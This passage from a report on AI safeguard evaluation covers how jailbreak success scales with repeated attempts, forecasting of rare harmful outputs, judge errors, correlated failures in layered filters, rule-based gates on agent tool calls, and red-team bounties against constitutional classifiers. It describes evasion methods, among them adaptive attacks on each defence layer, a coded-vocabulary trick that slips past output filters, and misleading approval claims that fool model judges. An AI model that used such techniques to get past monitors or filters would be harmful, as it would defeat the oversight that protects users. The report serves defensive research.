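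Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B), three attack methods and two judges. Most attempts used a randomly reworded or altered version of the request, not an exact repeat. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the naive forecast. In one case, the method predicted 89.4% and the naive forecast 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%. Both target models looked much safer in single attempts than over many. One attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

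In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues had already reported a power law from experiments, without deriving it from a distribution:

−log(success rate after N attempts) ≈ a × N^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(success rate) nearly equals the unanswered share, so the two laws agree, with b equal to α.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed exponent exists. In this model, each request has a barrier E, with an average per-attempt probability of e^(−E), and the barriers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The unanswered share is then roughly the average of exp(−N e^(−E)) over all requests. For very large N, the exponent of the apparent power law is about

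log(N e^(−μ)) / σ²

which keeps growing with N. The two models differ in how many requests they assume to be nearly immune. A beta distribution allows many more probabilities extremely close to zero, and these requests hold out for a very long time.

Biroli fitted the model to results from five open language models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts and passed 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts would reduce the unanswered share by only about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1, but by 99% at an exponent of 2.

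For two Qwen models, Biroli used results from up to 100 variants of each request to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. Biroli's prediction of the share left unanswered was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta-binomial forecast was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and 2 for the other.

A curve can also bend because the test set is small. Once only the hardest of 400 requests is likely to remain unanswered, the unanswered share falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^N for that request. Biroli suggests that this explains an exponential decline other researchers had reported. A larger test set would delay the bend.

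Biroli gives good evidence against a fixed exponent for these models, but how much this matters in practice varies. For the smaller Qwen model, both forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only when fewer than one request in a thousand remained unanswered, and by then the difference would hardly matter to an attacker. For the larger Qwen model, they diverged earlier.

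The experiments also differ from ordinary use because most attempts added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. A check with altered characters showed the same pattern, however. In a blind check by a human, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge, so the success rates under the main judge greatly overstate the harm. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, but Biroli's model still gave the best forecasts.

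### Rare failures in a billion requests

A company also needs to know whether anything will go wrong across all the requests its product receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure among n requests, each sent once, as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

where p_i is the probability that request i produces the failure.

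Suppose the probability of failure is one in a million for every request. A test of 1,000 requests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. A billion requests would produce about 1,000 failures on average, and the chance of having none is about e^(−1000), which is effectively zero.

The average failure rate is enough to calculate the expected number of failures across many different requests, but not across repeated attempts at the same one. If one request in a million always caused the failure and the others never did, a billion requests would still cause about 1,000 failures. The company might be able to find and block those few dangerous requests, but if the risk were spread evenly, it would have no obvious requests to block.

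Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst request will be as the number of requests grows. They calculate p for each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of each score's rarity, and extend the line to rarer requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log p for the worst one by the same factor.

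Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4, so its forecast size falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | Chance of harm from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
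| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Measuring a probability of one in a million by counting would take millions of samples. For most of their tests, the researchers instead chose one specific harmful answer and multiplied the model's probabilities for its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. This method misses harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or more answers per request and checked each for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. The forecasts remained fairly accurate.

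The main tests gave machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to four Claude models, two of which had no safety training. The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. An underestimate gives the developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution.

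A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten leaves a wide margin, but it is much more informative than a test that found no failures. Its main weakness is the assumption that future requests resemble the test requests. The attackers in the study did not adapt to the model's answers, and new users may ask for things that nobody tested.

The largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but Biroli's results are a reason for caution, because a power law that fits well over one range can stop fitting in the next. However, the two studies concern opposite ends of the distribution, since Jones's forecasts depend on the few requests most likely to cause harm and Biroli's on the few that take the most attempts to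 succeed.

### How many samples, and when to stop

Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of one answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of requests. The majority label of three answers matched it for 95.1%, and that of ten answers for 97.8%. At temperature 0 alone, one answer was nearly always enough.

Agreement with the majority is a sensible measure of how a model usually behaves, but not of how secure it is. A request that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a majority label of "refusal". A tester who samples three answers has only a 14% chance of seeing it succeed, and one who samples ten has a 40% chance. A 95% chance requires 59 answers. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/p attempts, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. That means 300 attempts when p is 1% and three million when p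 is one in a million.

The number of different requests also matters, because 100 answers to each of 50 requests are not 5,000 independent tests. If half of the 50 requests succeed, the 95% margin of error for similar requests is about 14 percentage points, however many times the tester repeats each one. Feng's forecasts became less accurate in both directions. With 100 attempts per request, the average error grew from 1.7 to 2.9 points when the number of requests fell from 159 to 40.

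Testers often stop at the first success to save money, which is fine if they only want to know whether a request can succeed within the limit. It is a bad way to estimate p. Suppose a tester keeps asking until the first success and divides one by the number of attempts. If the true p is 1%, the average of such estimates will be

−[p / (1 − p)] × log p = 4.7%

because early successes produce very high estimates. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and continuing after a success avoids this bias.

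Larsen's estimate of how many attempts it takes to succeed has a different bias. Among request-model pairs in which the model fully complied at least once, the median expected number of attempts was two. But these were only 13% of all pairs, and selecting them excludes any request that would typically need hundreds of attempts.

The limit on attempts can change which attack looks more effective. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. The first succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When each could produce at most five answers, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The change also gave the second method fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

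### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 50 attempts for 39.5% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The choice of judge also greatly affected the results of Nguyen's repeated test of Llama 2. The measured success rate after 100 answers was 50% with the judge model, 80% with a classifier, and 100% with a check for the absence of refusal phrases, partly because that check counted incoherent answers as successes.

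For single answers, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In this formula, α is the true success rate, unrelated to the α of the beta distribution. TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so it measures a success rate of 60%. For the second, those rates are 76% and 16%, so it measures 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

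Testers should therefore check the judge separately on each model and attack method, and on the answers it selects as the best of many, not just on single answers from one model.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An unreliable attack can still have a high success rate when it is given many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts rises as k grows, while the chance that all k attempts succeed, p^k, falls.

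| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Success in all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Monteuuis and colleagues measured this difference on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured success rates fell by 12–24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so inconsistent judging caused it rather than unreliable attacks. With the judge's temperature at 1, the rate for ten verdicts in a row was 15 to 54 points lower than at 0. Some comparisons used only ten prompts, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

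Repetition can still help an attacker who needs many successes. If a project has 20 steps and each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of producing a usable answer, an attacker who can recognise a usable answer needs about 100 attempts per step on average, or 2,000 in total. A program could send that many in an afternoon unless the company blocked the account first. Repetition helps much less if the attacker cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, because mistakes in one step carry into the next.

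## Laboratory measurements of layered defences

Many of the experiments so far tested a model with no filters around it. In a deployed product, an attack usually has to get past several safeguards as well as the model's own refusals. If the safeguards fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everyone recommends layers, but hardly anyone says how much protection each one adds. This depends largely on whether the layers miss the same requests.

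### Correlated misses

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of harmful requests that two layers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same requests. The share that both layers miss is exactly

p1·p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

If each layer misses 10%, this reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Both layers miss | First layer's misses that the second catches |
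|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many harmful requests get through both layers as you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. The second layer still stops nearly half of the harmful requests that the first one misses.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. The recall figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor imply that its prompt check and answer check have a correlation of about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity, assuming that either check alone is enough to catch a case.

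Hard requests alone can produce such a correlation, even if the layers share no design flaw. Suppose one tax question in eight is hard, and each of the cooking assistant's two filters misses 80% of the hard questions and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of tax questions overall. Even if the filters err independently on the hard questions, 64% of those questions will get past both. That is 8% of all tax questions, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

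However, a low correlation does not guarantee that a layer is useful. If one layer misses 5% of requests and a second misses 50%, including everything the first misses, the second layer adds no protection. The correlation between their misses is still only 0.23, because two layers with very different miss rates cannot be highly correlated.

Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless requests, because they have to pass every layer. Seven layers that each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests would together refuse 30% if their errors were independent, but only 5% if they all refused the same requests.

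### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured these effects on a stack of seven safeguards. They worked mainly with Vicuna 7B, which has weak refusals, and repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. The attacks used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

Both of their main attacks used knowledge of which safeguard was in place to search for prompts that would get past it. One recombined stock sentences around the request, and the other had a language model rewrite the request using the target's replies. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Vicuna with one safeguard in place, and how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

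| Safeguard | Recombining attack | Rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard classifier, on prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Vote over several altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of a middle layer's activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
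| Probe of an early layer's activations | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Added instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to the recombining attack. The guard classifier cut that attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but let the rewriting attack through 19% of the time. The rewriting attack made a median of 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the recombining attack, so the number of attempts cannot explain why it did better against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard flagged the recombined prompts because they resembled jailbreak attempts, whereas the rewritten requests resembled harmless ones.

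The rewriting attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% with the guard, so the guard seems to have added very little against that attack, although the two figures come from separate searches. The added instructions showed the opposite pattern. They did nothing against the recombining attack, but the rewriting attack succeeded only 7% of the time with them in place.

#### A good detector that blocked nothing

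The probe of the middle layer had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts from the recombining attack.

The probe blocked any prompt that scored above −5.2, but the attack had lowered the scores of harmful prompts to −10.5 or below, so the probe blocked none of them. Its high AUROC accurately measured how well it ranked ordinary prompts, but not how well it would rank prompts written to fool it.

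The threshold did not carry over well to other harmless text either. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set it to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. The early-layer probe was worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts than at separating two collections of harmless text, so it was largely detecting topics.

#### Different prompts for different safeguards

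Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about joint failure. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the formula with ρ describes. The third, which matters most to a company, is how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

With tailored prompts, the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This is less convincing evidence of shared weaknesses than it looks, because when the researchers ran the recombining attack three times with no safeguard, the successes of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another.

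That correlation arises because some requests succeed against the model more easily than others, so any two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones. No safeguard could have caused it. Only five of the 21 pairs had a correlation above 0.62, and none exceeded that figure by more than 0.026. The three comparisons between unprotected runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard reduced the average correlation among the fifteen pairs from 0.59 to 0.17.

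The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion. A language model had graded the answers, so one of the two authors also graded some by hand. Replacing the model's labels with these raised the attack success rates by up to six points but did not change the result.

#### The same prompt for every safeguard

The researchers then gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The early-layer probe and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. Four of the seven safeguards did this for nearly every prompt, while the guard blocked 786 of the 800. The researchers also scored the unprotected model. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken the two inactive filters for working filters that missed the same attacks.

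#### The whole stack

Attacks on all seven layers together succeeded for 2.3% of requests, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the guard, the other six layers together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six on its own. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

The 57% is higher than the 47% of requests that got past all six layers when the researchers attacked each layer on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this gap to interactions between the layers, but chance variation between searches probably explains a good part of it. Requiring success in several separate searches lowers the estimate even when the safeguards do nothing. By the formula, two runs against the unprotected model that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, would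 both succeed on only 67%.

The drawback of stacking is clearer, as the full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, including 23 that Vicuna had not refused under any single safeguard. Here the layers did interact, since the added instructions changed how the model answered and the vote changed which answer the user received. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts sampled from OR-Bench. The guard alone gave nearly the same protection against the recombining attack as the full stack and refused 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

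### Why the layers may still be useful

Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards whose shared failures clearly exceeded those of two attacks on an unprotected model. They also could not show that any two safeguards had usefully different blind spots. These results do not show that layers are useless, partly because the measurements were imprecise. The 95% interval for a pair's correlation was typically 0.34 wide, so moderate differences between pairs could have gone unnoticed. On Llama 2 without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the correlation between two runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, so almost any correlation between safeguards would have been hard to distinguish from this baseline.

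A layer also helps whenever it catches something the others miss, even if their failures are correlated. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their misses is 0.62, 6.6% of attacks get past both, so the second layer still stops about a third of what gets past the first.

The method is also least informative about the best safeguards. The guard blocked nearly every recombined prompt, which left too few failures to compare with those of other safeguards. A study of correlated failures needs safeguards that fail often, which companies presumably try not to deploy.

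The added instructions would look useless in a test that used only the recombining attack, and the guard would look nearly useless in a test that used only the rewriting attack. Because a company does not know which attack it will face, keeping both defences could make sense, although the instructions also caused the most false refusals. Only an attack on the combination would show how much protection it gives.

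### Filters that catch most published jailbreaks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. Of the ten published jailbreak methods they tested, nearly all could be detected by at least one of six filters. They ran the filters around seven models, including GPT-4o, with 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic, such as an account of how bomb technology has changed over the decades.

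The best filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of model and jailbreak method. For requests with no jailbreak, the six filters performed as follows.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
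| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Detection by at least one of the six filters is a weak standard, because one of them flags everything. A product that blocked whatever any filter flagged would stop every jailbreak and every harmless request in this test. The result for o3 is more impressive, but its false alarms would still be a problem. If 100 of 10,000 requests about such topics were harmful, o3 would flag 99 of them and about 1,386 harmless ones. Ordinary requests would cause fewer false alarms, because most of them resemble harmful ones less closely. Using o3 also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation.

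The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xin and colleagues used existing attacks, most of them designed to defeat a model and not the filter beside it. Alotaibi and Ahmed let their attackers search for prompts that each safeguard would accept. For example, their filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that carried a known string of gibberish but none of the prompts from the recombining attack, which were fluent sentences. Nasr's team found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks when testing defences against prompt injection.

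Some of the hopeful study's results also support this. One method in the study, like the rewriting attack, uses a language model to revise its prompts. LlamaGuard let through 48% of that method's attempts on GPT-4o, though not all of those produced a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their budget did not allow large numbers of attempts.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered defence that stopped all the standard attacks they tried on a set of especially harmful requests. But an attack that targeted the layers one by one succeeded on 71% of those requests.

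### Rules and judges around an agent

Language model agents use tools to send email, edit files or spend money. Developers can place a gate between the agent and its tools to check each proposed action before it happens. Some gates apply fixed rules, and others use a language model to judge the action. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) investigated whether the two kinds of gate fail independently.

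The study used 1,119 labelled actions, of which a gate should have blocked 560. The rule-based gate searched the text of each action for 174 patterns, and four chat models served as judges. The table counts an action as caught if the gate blocked it or referred it to a person.

| Pair of gates | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
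| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Misses were significantly correlated for every pair of judges, but for none of the four pairings of a judge with the rules. Choosing judges from different companies did not clearly help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar overlap in a panel of nine model judges, which was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

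Yang could not establish why the judges fail together, but estimated that between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure of difficulty, comes from some actions being hard for all the judges. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that shared difficulty is enough to make independently written versions of a program fail on the same inputs.

A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it adds to a layered defence. When Yang added a set of rules about cloud computing, the rule-based gate's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (now counting referrals to a person as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. The rule-based gate as a whole caught 17 to 28 dangerous actions that such a panel had missed, depending on which three judges were on it, while a fourth judge caught at most 13.

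Referring actions to a person can also make a gate look better than it is. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is fair only if someone reviews the referrals.

The evidence that rules and judges miss dangerous actions independently is encouraging but weak. Yang's formal tests did not establish independence, and the 1.3% in the table is only seven actions. The developers had also tuned the rules on two of the three sets of test actions. On the third, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another research team's set of 558 risky code snippets, the rules missed 431, and their misses overlapped more with the judges' misses.

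In this study, no attacker adapted to the gates. The rules are a blocklist applied to commands, and someone who knows the patterns can write a dangerous command that matches none of them. A blocklist can be a useful second layer against ordinary mistakes because its errors differ from a judge's, but it can still fail against a deliberate attack.

### Rules about actions and rules about words

A rule can give a much stronger guarantee if it applies to the action instead of looking for suspicious text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which have a fixed structure. Each call consists of the tool's name and arguments of known types, such as a recipient or an amount. A program can check these exactly and block every call that no rule allows, as an allow list does for text.

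Suppose the cooking assistant can order groceries through a tool that takes a shop and an amount. Its owner permits an order only if the shop is on an approved list and

amount already spent today + amount of this order ≤ $50

A user can ask for a $400 order in any language or style, and hidden instructions in a web page can mislead the model completely. The gate still receives the order as a shop and an amount, and $400 is over the $50 limit. The gate does not have to recognise every wording, because every request must become the same kind of call before anything happens.

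A rule about words has no such bottleneck, because many different texts can have the same effect on a reader. Blocking the word "tax" stops only one of the many ways to give tax advice, while a $50 limit on orders prevents exactly what the owner wanted to prevent.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which rules a gate can enforce exactly. Every violation must become definite at a particular step, which the gate can then refuse, and the gate must be able to track the facts that the rule depends on. For the cooking assistant, these conditions divide possible rules as follows.

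| Rule | What the gate needs to know | Exact check possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $50 a day | Amounts and dates | Yes |
| Order only from approved shops | The shop's identifier | Yes |
| Send nothing after the user withdraws access | Whether access has been withdrawn | Yes |
| Never email anyone tax advice | What the message means | No |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation, eventually | The future | No |

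The rule about tax advice requires a judge, so it has all the difficulties of semantic filters. Ray added one short, misleading claim of approval to the text that 11 model judges read, without changing the requests. For eight of the judges, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The same claim would not affect the $50 limit, because the gate enforcing it reads only the shop, the amount and its own records.

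Ray also tested gates that used a small model as the judge. One cut the success rate of attacks on an agent from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls. In a separate comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and five succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so tests on recorded actions cannot fully predict how a gate will perform.

#### What a proof covers

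In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate with rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The gate allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no information is missing. They proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules.

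The guarantee holds only if the gate's information about orders, accounts and approvals is correct, every call that matters goes through the gate, and the rules express what the owner wants. The proof does not establish any of these conditions. For example, if the owner meant to set a $50 limit but typed $500, the gate will enforce the $500 limit.

In a customer-service test, agents without the gate made at least 33 tool calls that the rules prohibited, and agents with it made none. When the gate returned explanations with its refusals, the agents' success at ordinary tasks hardly changed (73% without the gate and 71% with it). In a second test, which included direct attempts to make agents misbehave, the gate reduced the success rate of these attempts from 58% to 6%. The remaining successful attempts must have come from calls that the rules allowed or from something other than a tool call,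 since the gate stopped every call that the rules denied.

In the second test, protection reduced success at ordinary tasks much more, from 53% to 12.5%, mainly because the gate let agents read information but not change anything. An exact gate can therefore also cause a kind of false refusal, by perfectly enforcing a rule that forbids useful work.

Shi and colleagues try to reduce this problem by adapting the rules to each task. A language model drafts the rules, and a separate program checks whether each later change would allow any new calls. Changes that allow new calls need approval, while those that only remove permissions take effect at once. A misled model therefore cannot expand its own permissions without approval, although the approver can still make a mistake. In one benchmark, this method reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1%, and only 6% of changes needed approval.

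Writing the same rules into a model's instructions is much less reliable. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was given the written policy and still violated it in 13–15% of the episodes designed to provoke violations. A guard model trained for the task reduced this to about 8%. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and recommends a fixed mechanism for any rule that can be defined concretely.

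Many rules about language do not meet that condition. An exact gate can limit who receives the cooking assistant's emails, but an approved recipient could still get a message full of tax advice. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates for tool calls, explicitly excludes policies about what an agent may say. If a chatbot's only action is to reply to its user, such a gate has almost nothing to check.

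## Red-teaming of deployed safeguards

The developer of a chatbot that only talks has to rely on refusals and classifiers, which will sometimes fail. Benchmarks measure how many attacks on a fixed list succeed. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system at its owner's invitation or as independent testers, can also show how much time, skill and money a new attack takes. For example, two versions of the cooking assistant might get the same benchmark score because each declines 99% of the tax questions, even though a beginner can get past one in ten minutes and a specialist needs a week to get past the other.

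### Classifiers trained from written rules

Much of the public evidence concerns a defence built by Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For the cooking assistant, the list might allow splitting a restaurant bill and block working out income tax. A language model then writes example requests and answers of each kind, and software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.

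Two classifiers learn from the results. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as it is generated, estimating after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. When a new threat emerges, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with about full detail.

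In one report that looked like a universal jailbreak, the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through afterward.

The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions. Anthropic then built a more practical set of classifiers and tested it with automated attacks. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. These figures for everyday use describe a system that had faced only automated attacks, since the human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the overcautious prototype.

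### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long, innocent document, where the prompt classifier failed to recognise it, or have the model answer in a private vocabulary. Suppose a user tells the cooking assistant to write "flour" for income and "sugar" for tax. To a filter that checks only the output, the answer "Set aside a fifth of the flour as sugar" looks like odd baking advice.

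Such tricks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% and 32% under two attacks of this type. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find a version with a smaller loss.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It made evasion harder but used 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, as OpenAI does in its two-step monitor. False alarms at this first stage use some extra computation but don't bother users.

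In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers put the probe's work at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

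Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either alone, probably because these scores correlated less with each other than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

The probe has to judge an answer before the answer is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes, and used softmax to give the most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. A low-scoring opening then gets almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for treating it as harmless.

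Paid testers attacked four versions of the system for top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
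| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

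A rate based on a single success is very uncertain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Pooling the three newer versions gives better evidence of progress. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, and chance alone would produce a drop that large less than 5% of the time.

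The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement. The later paper found that the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and that both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The final version's clearest gain is that it uses less compute.

Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that answered every question, but a footnote reports that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. A rate per thousand queries therefore depends on who sends them, since an expert with good tools can get far more out of a thousand attempts than a typical bounty hunter.

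### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful requests are rare, most of what a word list blocks can be harmless, and the same is true of a far more accurate classifier. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In 10 million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags are correct.

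The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), c is the share of harmful requests caught, and f is the share of harmless requests flagged. The table keeps c at 95% and f at 0.05%, and shows what happens in 10 million requests.

| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
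|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 or 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

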